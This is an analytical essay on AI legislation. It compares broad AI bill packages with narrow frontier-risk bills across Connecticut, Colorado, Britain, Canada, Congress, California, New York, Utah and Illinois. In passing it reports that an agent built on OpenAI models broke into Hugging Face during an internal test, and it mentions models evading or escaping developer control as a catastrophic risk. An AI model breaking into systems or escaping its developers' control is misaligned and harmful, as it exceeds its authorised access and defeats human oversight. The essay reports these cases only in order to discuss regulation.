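Connecticut's SB 5 is closer to the bills now before Congress. It is a broad package that includes frontier rules, and the legislature published successive drafts, so anyone can see what changed. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the bill's 39 sections, which cover subscription terms, companion chatbots, hiring software, hidden labels in AI-generated media, layoff notices, computer science lessons, minors' use of social media and much else.

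Section 2, the frontier part of the law, has the same computing and revenue thresholds as the California and New York laws, as Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) notes. If an employee who works on serious risks reports, with reasonable cause, a danger to the public due to a catastrophic risk, a frontier developer may not punish them for it. By January 2027, large developers must also set up a channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with their officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report.

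SB 5's catastrophic-risk rules are real, but they are only a small part of what a frontier bill normally contains. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, treats whistleblower protection as a common addition to safety plans and risk assessments. SB 5 protects whistleblowers but requires neither safety plans nor risk assessments. It also requires no incident reporting, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, which says the law borrows "the language of frontier AI laws, but not the full architecture".

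The first draft of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) did not contain the missing elements, so the legislature did not bargain them away. It did weaken the whistleblower section. The table compares the first draft with the version that became law.

| | First draft | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Events that can make a risk catastrophic | Expert help with weapons; serious crimes or malicious computer activity without human oversight; a model evading control | Expert help with weapons; serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight |
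| Large developer's duty after a report | Investigate, and immediately eliminate any danger it confirms | Give reasonable updates on the investigation and on any action |
| Updates to the employee | Monthly until the case closes | "Reasonable" |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1,000 per violation | $1,000 per violation |

Safety advocates would notice first that evading control was dropped from the list of acts, since many of them care most about loss of control. The practical effect is probably modest, because both versions require harm on the scale usual in frontier bills, and a model that escaped its developer would most likely do that much damage through a cyberattack or another act still on the list. Removing the duty to investigate and eliminate the danger matters more. The first draft required a company that confirmed an employee's warning to act on it, while the law requires the company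 to tell the employee what, if anything, it has done.

The penalty was weak from the start. A company with $500 million in revenue could break the rules a thousand times and owe $1 million. The attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to comply, and such an order would matter more than the fine.

The cuts seem to have come late. A Connecticut General Assembly (2026) text from the committee stage still used the first draft's opening definition of catastrophic risk. In their April 22 analysis, the legislature's researchers list the frontier provisions among those that the Senate then changed in a large amendment. The same amendment removed provisions on state employees' collective bargaining agreements and on synthetic content, and rewrote the rules on chatbots and hiring software. It also added about a dozen sections on new subjects, including limits on minors' use of social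 media.

Testimony at the March hearing gives little support to the idea that allies traded the frontier rules away. The *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) of the Connecticut General Assembly's General Law Committee records that Connecticut Voices for Children, an advocacy group, praised the whistleblower protections but considered the bar for "catastrophic risk" extremely high and asked for additional tiers of risk modelled on the EU's. A teachers' union, AFT Connecticut, also supported the whistleblower protections. The main request to narrow the section came from an alliance of universities and other institutions, which wanted to ensure that "frontier developer" excluded academic researchers and small start-ups. Private bargaining in April may have gone differently.

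A telecommunications association, a staffing association, restaurants, private colleges and the state's main business lobby all concentrated on the bill's employment rules, which would have applied to their members. Hardly any of those members will ever train a frontier model. If these groups had defeated the bill, its frontier section would have failed because of a dispute about hiring software.

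That had more or less happened to Connecticut's previous AI bill, SB 2, which passed the Senate in 2025 but failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, saying the bill could hamper innovation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 5 replaced SB 2's single framework for high-risk AI with many narrower duties. The legislature passed SB 5 on May 1, 2026. Six days later, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked Lamont to veto it and warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment", Broadband Breakfast reports. Lamont signed it on May 27, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

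The official description of the law fits Leicht's worry that politicians will satisfy a varied movement with something other than catastrophic-risk rules. The legislature called the bill an act "concerning online safety", and the Connecticut Governor's Office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) put children in the headline. A voter who read only those descriptions would not learn that the law dealt with frontier models. However, the law's title does not affect how well the frontier section protects an employee at an AI company.

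One late addition could help efforts to regulate frontier AI. The Senate's amendment created a pilot programme that lets the consumer protection department approve up to five outside bodies to verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, had asked the committee for a similar programme. The pilot is much weaker than Illinois's audit requirement, but it would give the state some experience with outside verifiers.

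Whether Connecticut lost anything by passing a broad package depends on what it would have passed otherwise. The frontier section contains little compared with California's SB 53. But if the alternative was no frontier law, the package was a modest gain, and it came with many rules that other groups wanted.

### What Colorado's harm-focused law met on its own

Colorado helps separate the effects of packaging from the general difficulty of regulating AI. Its 2024 AI Act had no section on frontier AI and targeted discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), companies' main duties were to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes, carry out impact assessments, notify consumers, and let them correct errors and appeal.

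Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree in the regular 2025 session. Several competing bills died in a special session later that year, and the legislature only postponed the start to June 30, 2026, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Polis formed a working group in October, and the legislature adopted the group's proposal almost word for word the following spring. Meanwhile, Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original Act. Polis signed the replacement on May 14, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

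The replacement for Colorado's 2024 Act drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. Companies must still tell people when an automated system is used to make an important decision about them and explain a bad outcome, and people can ask for corrections and for a human to reconsider some decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, and *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, agree on which duties were deleted, but the former calls them burdensome and the latter calls them important safety and testing requirements. The 2024 Act never took effect, and its successor starts on January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

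Connecticut and Colorado have fairly similar rules on automated decisions about jobs, although Connecticut put its rules in a 39-section package and Colorado had a separate law. Both states rely mainly on disclosure, and neither requires companies to assess their systems for bias in advance. Opposition from business and a sceptical Democratic governor seem to have mattered more than the number of subjects in the bill. That makes it harder to blame the broad package for the weakness of Connecticut's frontier section.

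Colorado's 2024 Act still shows why safety groups should choose partners carefully. A group that puts its rules into a bill like that one also faces opposition from the employers, lenders and landlords whom the other provisions would regulate. The supporters of those provisions bring votes, but in Colorado they could not save the strictest parts of their own law.

### Delay in Britain and death in Canada

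Britain is the clearest case of a government setting aside a narrow bill for a broad one. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative plans, repeated the promise in more cautious terms. *The Guardian* later reported that ministers had intended to introduce a short bill within months. The bill would have required companies to hand over their models for testing by the government's AI Security Institute, which until then had relied on voluntary agreements to test models.

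In June 2025 *The Guardian* reported that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had delayed AI regulation by at least a year and wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would also deal with copyright. Musicians, authors and film-makers had been fighting the government in Parliament over the use of their work to train AI, and ministers needed to offer them something. The government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no frontier bill, more than two years after one was promised.

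Critics of broad packages can fairly cite this case, because the frontier rules were ready to go into a short bill and then had to wait for an agreement on copyright. But ministers had delayed the bill before they decided to broaden it. According to the same report, they had chosen to wait and align themselves with the Trump administration because they feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The same fear might have led them to shelve the short bill too, and the plan for a bigger one may have been partly a respectable way to postpone a decision.

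Britain's frontier rules were delayed, and Parliament never voted on their text. Canada's bill got much further before it died. In June 2022 the government introduced Bill C-27, which combined a new consumer privacy law, a tribunal to hear privacy cases, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The AI part would have required those responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and left the definition of high-impact to later regulations. It had no section on frontier AI. After ChatGPT appeared, the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments in November 2023 that would have added duties for general-purpose systems.

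A House of Commons committee began reviewing the bill clause by clause in spring 2024, starting with the privacy provisions. It was still working on the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on January 6, 2025, and Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and killed the bill.

The privacy and AI parts of the bill both moved slowly, and each took committee time from the other. The AI part was behind the privacy part in the queue, and a separate AI bill might have reached a committee sooner. But the AI part was at least as controversial. Critics complained that the government had consulted too little before introducing it and had left too many important questions to regulations, and some privacy advocates wanted to split the bill because they thought the AI part was delaying theirs. A political crisis killed both parts in January 2025, and it would also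 have killed a stand-alone AI bill that was still in committee.

For people worried about catastrophe, the loss was also smaller than it might appear. The general-purpose duties were proposed amendments to a bill written for other purposes, and no Canadian frontier bill was competing with them. Adopted packages may not last either. President Biden issued a broad executive order in 2023, and his successor revoked it in January 2025.

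### Do bundled measures pass more often?

Four cases are too few to show whether packaging helps or hurts on average. Political scientists have studied the question with much larger samples, though mostly in the US Congress and on subjects other than AI.

Glen Krutz's *Hitching a Ride* (2001) is the standard work on omnibus bills, which combine measures from many policy areas. Krutz counts a major bill as omnibus if it is unusually long and covers at least three broad policy areas or ten narrower topics. He attributes the success of these bills to a "nucleus", a core with enough support to carry the whole bill, such as a budget that Congress must pass to keep the government running. Party leaders attach smaller measures to it. A member who dislikes one attachment will usually accept it rather than vote against the nucleus, and a president who would veto that attachment as a separate bill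 must accept or veto the whole package.

In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson compared the texts of bills and laws to find "hitchhikers", bills that failed on their own but became law as provisions of other bills. Congress looked more productive and less partisan when they included these bills, which standard counts of legislative success miss. They found that more Senate bills became law as hitchhikers on House bills than by passing separately.

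On this evidence, joining a larger bill is a common and often successful way to legislate in Washington, but that doesn't mean any given bill would do better in a package. Leaders choose what to attach, and they have good reason to prefer measures that are inexpensive, technical or already agreed. If those measures were likely to pass anyway, their high success rate would partly reflect how they were chosen rather than the effect of being attached. The research also measures whether a measure became law, which is little guide to how much its sponsors gave up. In the terms of the earlier calculation, it is better evidence about *q*, the broad bill's chance of passing, than about *r*, the share of the frontier content that survives.

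Krutz's idea of a nucleus explains some of the differences between the AI cases. The EU's AI Act already had the Commission's support and a likely majority when the frontier rules were added. In Connecticut, the rules on children, chatbots and social media may have served as the nucleus, since the governor, who had threatened to veto the previous AI bill, was glad to announce this one as protection for young people. Canada's bill had no nucleus, because its two main parts were both in trouble and neither could help the other pass.

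It matters to a safety group whether it joins a bill that legislators already need to pass or helps assemble a new one. Congress passes a defence bill every year and must regularly fund the government. Frontier provisions could be added to either kind of bill without the group adopting anyone's agenda on jobs or copyright. A new package that covers every AI issue is as long as an omnibus bill but lacks the deadline that makes such bills pass.

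### The packages before Congress

The American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516, has that problem. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Jay Obernolte introduced it on April 27, 2026. The two had led the House's bipartisan task force on AI. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes the bill as a collection of more than 20 bipartisan proposals, many based on the task force's report. Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026) mentions pilot programmes, prize competitions to encourage innovation in federal agencies, and changes to government procurement. Other parts deal with deepfakes, education and whistleblowers.

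According to MacKenzie in *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill*, the bill's standards, testing frameworks and evaluation tools are voluntary for AI laboratories. The bill therefore contained little on frontier AI even before negotiations began. Its sponsors had chosen proposals that already had support in both parties, and these did not include binding duties on frontier developers. A package made up only of proposals everyone accepts can look harmless to frontier rules because it deletes none, but it can still use up the time in which Congress might have passed some.

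The bill's breadth has not brought quick progress so far. GovInfo's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), the official record, shows that the House referred it to seven committees, from Agriculture to Ways and Means, each for the parts within its own field. In early September, LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in the science committee, with five sponsors. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte has since put more effort into the FRONTIER Act, the narrower successor to his June draft.

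A bill described as broad can still be narrow in scope. One example is the SAFE AI Act, which two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, outlined on November 19 together with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls it "broad, ambitious legislation", but everything the announcement describes concerns frontier models: safety frameworks, incident reports, transparency, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. States could adopt stronger protections. The bill is ambitious in its stringency, but it covers only frontier AI, so any comparison of success rates should count it with the narrow bills.

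Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, added to the confusion in July by using the name "SAFE AI Act" for a different proposal. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes his version as a process for testing and verifying models, led by the government's standards institute, within a broad framework that also covers AI agents and a fund for retraining workers. The parts could pass as separate bills, so his framework might work as a list of demands rather than a single package.

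Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act goes furthest in both directions. Jayapal, a Washington Democrat and former chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published the framework on October 1, 2026. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies would have to show in isolated government facilities that high-risk systems are safe, and get federal approval, before releasing them. Companies would also have to maintain emergency shutdown controls that federal inspectors could trigger, and executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

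Those demands are stricter than anything in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, and they come with an equally large economic programme. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Boards would need a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist. Developers would have to pay for copyrighted works, and a tax on certain uses of data would fund payments to the public. Cloud providers and chip companies that might accept safety testing would have to fight the bill to avoid being broken up.

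Jayapal's framework could lose most of its frontier provisions and still be stricter than the laws now in force. Requiring approval before release would, on its own, do more to stop a dangerous model than requiring a published safety plan. A safety group that backed the framework would be betting that the approval requirement would outlast the other provisions in negotiations, and nothing in the package makes that likely. Legislators could just as easily compromise by keeping the copyright payments and dropping the testing. The question is hypothetical for now because Jayapal has not turned the framework into a bill, and even the term "AI company" is still undefined.

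## Do bills confined to frontier risk fare better?

Bills confined to frontier risk avoid disputes over hiring software and copyright, but they can fail for other reasons. California's governor vetoed one in 2024, Utah's House shelved a similar bill in 2026 under pressure from the White House, and Congress had passed none by the end of November 2026. California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier laws, though the sponsors in California and New York first had to give up their strictest demands. The stringency ratings in the table are relative to the other bills.

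| Bill | Scope | Stringency | Decisive opponent | Outcome and stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Frontier risk, plus a public computing cluster | High: shutdown capability, limits on release, yearly audits | Governor Newsom | Veto; he said the bill ignored how people use models and lacked evidence |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Frontier risk, plus a public computing cluster | Low: published plans, incident reports | None | Law; Newsom said it balanced safety and innovation |
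| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Frontier risk | High at first, low after amendment | None, but Governor Hochul insisted on cuts | Law; she wanted a common standard with California |
| HB 286, Utah (2026) | Frontier risk and children's safety on chatbots | Low | The White House | No final vote; contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda" |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Frontier risk | Medium: adds independent audits | None | Law |
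| Romney group's bill, Congress (2024) | Frontier risk | High: federal review before release | No single one | No vote before the session ended |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, Congress (2025) | Advanced AI systems | High: compulsory federal testing before release | No single one | No vote |
| AI Kill Switch Act, Congress (2026) | The most powerful AI systems | High: government shutdown orders | No single one | In committee in late November 2026 |

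### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. It also covered modified versions of such a model if another company had spent $10 million or more on the changes, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI*.

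Most of the duties applied before training began. The developer had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the shutdown duty covered only models the company directly controlled, so a developer that published its weights would not have had to shut down other people's copies. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage by means such as weapons or attacks on infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

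The bill also would have required yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the rules. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to verify their customers' identities. Michigan Public (2024) stressed that the bill would have made companies legally liable for harm their models caused. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a plan and following it, but under SB 1047 a court could have ruled the plan itself inadequate.

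Legislators had already softened the bill in August 2024. They dropped a proposed new regulatory agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it, limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care". Several large AI companies, venture capitalists and California Democrats in Congress still opposed it, while Elon Musk and the actors' union supported it. The Senate passed it by 30 votes to 9 and the Assembly by 48 to 16, six votes short of the 54 the Assembly would have needed to override a veto.

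### Did Newsom veto it for being too narrow?

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Part of his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does sound like a complaint that the bill was too narrow. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be equally or more dangerous. But he also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them, which suggests it was too broad. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reproduced this confusion. Its headline gives over-breadth as the reason for the veto, but its first sentence reports that Newsom found the bill "insufficiently broad".

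Both complaints are about which systems and uses the bill covered. Newsom wanted the rules to depend on whether a company used AI in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He praised the Legislature for sending him separate proposals on deepfakes, job losses and other current risks, and did not ask it to combine these with frontier risk. He said he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days, and those bills were also narrow. The message therefore gives no reason to think he would have signed a broad package.

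In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that regulating AI by use is the wrong approach to catastrophic risk. It would let companies develop a dangerous system unsafely and then restrict what people may do with it. He sees no way to enforce such restrictions on users, let alone on the system. His argument is strong for a model that can help build a weapon or escape its developer's control, since either could happen whatever use the developer had declared. It is weaker for a hiring tool, where the harm comes from how the employer uses it and a regulator can inspect that use.

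Newsom's later decisions are better evidence of what bothered him. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, does not cover the small, specialised models he mentioned in his veto message, and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. If he had rejected SB 1047 mainly because it did not cover smaller models, he should have rejected SB 53 too.

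Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a supplement to the Future of Privacy Forum's review of state bills, describes SB 7 as a bill on employers' use of automated decision systems. It would have required notice to workers, limited the purposes of such systems and given workers access to their data. Newsom had said in 2024 that he preferred regulation of critical decisions, which SB 7 offered, but he still found the bill too burdensome. Across the three decisions, the burden on companies predicts his choice better than the breadth of coverage does. His 2024 message is further evidence, since he reminded legislators in its third paragraph that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

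The two frontier bills are hard to compare directly because other circumstances had changed by 2025. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on frontier models, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. That gave him the expert backing he had complained was missing. The Trump administration had also abandoned its predecessor's approach to AI safety, which made it harder to argue that California should wait for federal action. SB 1047 may also have helped its successor, because a bill that mostly requires disclosure looks moderate beside one that could have kept a model off the market.

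### How Utah's bill died

HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), was a mild bill sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a state representative who used to work at Google and belongs to the ruling Republican Party. He borrowed much of its structure from California's SB 53. The bill had the same computing and revenue thresholds, a similar definition of catastrophic risk and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It was slightly stricter in places. Developers would have had to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, and the maximum penalty was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

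However, HB 286 covered child safety as well as frontier risk. A large developer whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would have needed a child-protection plan. It would also have had to report cases in which the chatbot treated a child in a way that, if a person had done it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe distress. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* groups HB 286 with bills in Illinois, Nebraska and Tennessee that went beyond California's text.

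Fiefia's public case for the bill relied heavily on harm to children. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that he told the House about Adam, a teenager who had died by suicide after turning to a chatbot, and said the company had rushed the chatbot out without following its own safety protocols. Parents who had lost children to online harms supported the bill, as did the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Child-safety campaigners were thus backing a bill that contained catastrophic-risk rules, a small version of the alliance that some safety advocates fear.

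A Utah House committee backed HB 286 on January 27, 2026, with eight votes in favour, none against and two members not voting, according to the report by its chair, Hawkins (2026). On February 5 the House "circled" the bill, or put it on hold, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). A week later the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the state Senate's Republican majority leader, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable".

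The dates show that the letter can't have caused the hold, although UPR's account puts the letter first. Private pressure still might have caused it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which published the letter's contents on February 15, cites a source who said that White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. The officials offered no changes that would make it acceptable, and one reportedly said that nothing Fiefia could do would make him happy.

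The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on March 3, and BillTrack50 (2026) shows it in the file of bills not passed on March 6. Broadband Breakfast says the bill died in the Senate, but the legislative history kept by the Better Utah Institute, a progressive advocacy group, records no Senate stage. Broadband Breakfast may have named the Senate because the letter went to a senator.

The White House opposed HB 286 despite the bill's child-protection duties, even though President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had hinted at an exemption for child safety, as the law firm Mintz (2026) points out. The administration's letter gave no legal reason. The clearest explanation came from Mike Schultz, the Speaker of Utah's House, who said he could understand the administration's concerns about states legislating on national security (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks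 Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). His remark suggests that the administration opposed the bill because of its frontier provisions, even though this meant opposing the child-safety provisions too.

Schultz added that the House would "for sure" move ahead with another of Fiefia's bills, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, which had no frontier provisions. The House sent it to the Senate, but a separate BillTrack50 (2026) entry shows that it was also filed among the bills not passed on March 6. Leaving out frontier rules was evidently not enough to get a child-safety bill through that session. AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reports that the administration's resistance also stalled AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri, two other Republican states.

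Fiefia defied the president and still won the Republican primary on June 23, beating Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, by 69.5 percent to 30.5. He had made AI regulation a centrepiece of his campaign and, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), attacked the money that AI political action committees were spending. His win may not show that voters supported HB 286, however. In KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026), the political scientist Damon Cann instead cites Fiefia's youth and energy, his popularity with voters he already represented in the House, and some people's irritation with McCay over the new state flag. Cann does blame a data centre project for the defeat of the Senate president, Stuart Adams, on the same night.

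Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, lost his race for Congress that week. One win and one loss can't show whether frontier bills help their sponsors at the polls. But Fiefia's margin shows that a Republican can sponsor such a bill against the White House's wishes and keep the support of Republican voters. That may reassure legislators in other Republican states.

### Federal bills that never reached a vote

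In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks before release. The senators had published an outline in April, but they introduced the bill only about two weeks before the session ended and Romney retired, so it had no realistic chance of passing.

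Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to an Energy Department testing programme before release, and would fine companies that refused at least $1 million a day. It had bipartisan sponsors and more than a year to advance, but the Senate never voted on it.

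The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, had more favourable timing. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

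The Kill Switch Act covers few companies because it applies only to systems that cost over $100 million to train at cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes systems that the company does not offer to others and incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on November 26, although Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the session ended in early January.

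Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have introduced bills to pause AI development, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. Neither has become law. Both came late in the session and would require more than any of the proposals that have failed to get a vote.

Only a few percent of the bills introduced in Congress become law, so each of these failures is weak evidence by itself. Breadth has not visibly helped, though. Jay Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act deals with one subject and went to committee in May 2025. By late November 2026, neither it nor the much broader American Leadership in AI Act had received a markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

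### What California and New York gave up

SB 53 dropped the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a company from training or releasing a model. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models, imposes no general duty of reasonable care, and doesn't require cloud companies to check their customers. The cuts continued while the Legislature considered SB 53. The draft that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined in July required companies to publish risk assessments for models they used only internally, which no major developer did at the time. The final law instead requires them to send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office. The July draft also counted unauthorised access to a model's weights as a reportable incident, but the final law counts it only if it results in death or injury.

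New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its ban on releasing frontier models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm closely resembled the central rule in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and she presented the result as building on California's law to create a common benchmark. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the amending act, S 8828, among the state's enacted laws. The table shows how far the two states' positions converged.

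| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Company size test for the main duties | Over $100 million of training compute | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $100 million of training compute | Over $500 million in revenue |

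The penalties fell by more than the table suggests. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have owed $100 million for a first violation that caused serious harm. Under SB 53 it would owe at most $1 million. New York kept the 72-hour deadline, so the amended RAISE Act is a little stricter than California's law.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires the independent audits that SB 53 lacks, and it still became law in 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) observes that frontier laws have so far worked mainly through transparency and reports on safety tests. An audit adds an outside check on whether a company's published account is true, but it falls far short of a power to block a release. Illinois also had the advantage of going third. The largest developers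 already had to write safety plans for California and New York, so an audit of those plans was a smaller step for them in 2026 than it would have been in 2024.

### How often do AI bills pass at all?

Most AI bills fail, whatever their subject. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 144, or about 12 percent, became law. MultiState's earlier *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 136 of 1,136, almost the same rate. No government body publishes an official total. The closest equivalent is an estimate by Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves the legislatures. She estimated that roughly 1,000 bills were introduced and 100 enacted, PYMNTS reports.

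Other counts differ because people define an AI bill differently. Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) cites a Stanford report that counted 150 laws for 2025, while the Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 by September. Goodwin also says legislators were considering more than 1,500 bills in 2026.

A rate of 12 percent is a high benchmark for frontier bills, because most of the laws it counts require little or nothing of AI companies. Of MultiState's 144 laws, 67 restrict deepfakes, 27 contain no mandates and 22 bind only public bodies. The other 28, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, impose specific duties on private developers or deployers. Gluck and colleagues provide a better comparison. They tracked 210 bills that would directly or indirectly affect industry, of which 20, or 9.5 percent, had passed both chambers by the autumn of 2025.

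Frontier bills look fairly successful in this breakdown. About 3 percent of the category labels were for frontier or foundation models, or six or seven bills. Two of those, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, passed. Comprehensive bills, which cover several technologies and policy areas at once, made up about 2 percent of the labels, or four or five bills. None of the 20 bills that passed is listed as comprehensive.

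Chance could easily produce such a gap. Suppose seven frontier bills each had the ordinary 9.5 percent chance of passing, independently of the others. The probability that none would pass is 0.905⁷, or about 50 percent, and the probability that exactly one would pass is about 37 percent. Two or more would therefore pass roughly 14 percent of the time by luck alone, so the gap is weak evidence that frontier bills have an advantage.

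The figures for 2026 are less favorable. IAPP names Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah as states that introduced bills on catastrophic risk that year, following California and New York. Illinois was adopting SB 315 in May 2026, when MultiState's map of enacted AI safety laws included none of the other five. The success rate also depends on whether we count states or bills. IAPP mentions three Illinois frontier bills by number, and SB 315 is not one of them, so Illinois counts as a success by state but adds at least three failures if we count by bill.

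Sponsors also choose a bill's scope based on what they think their legislature and governor will accept. Wiener wrote SB 53 with the veto of SB 1047 in mind, and Hochul could use California's law as a model. Counting California, New York and Illinois as three independent successes would overstate the evidence, because California's law influenced the other two.

SB 1047 was confined to frontier risk, and Governor Newsom vetoed it, so a narrow scope isn't enough to make a bill law. No broader version reached him, so the cases can't show whether adding other subjects would have led him to sign it. A broader bill might have gained the support of unions and child-safety groups. It would also have drawn opposition from employers and social media companies, and presumably increased Newsom's worry about burdens on California's industry.

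### Stringency explains more than scope

Comparing bills within the same state is more informative than counting passes and failures. In California, the same senator sent the same governor two frontier bills of nearly the same scope, and only the milder one became law. In New York, Hochul signed after negotiating less stringent requirements, while the bill's scope stayed the same. CSIS describes an emerging consensus among the states that companies should implement and publish safety frameworks, which was the least demanding part of SB 1047.

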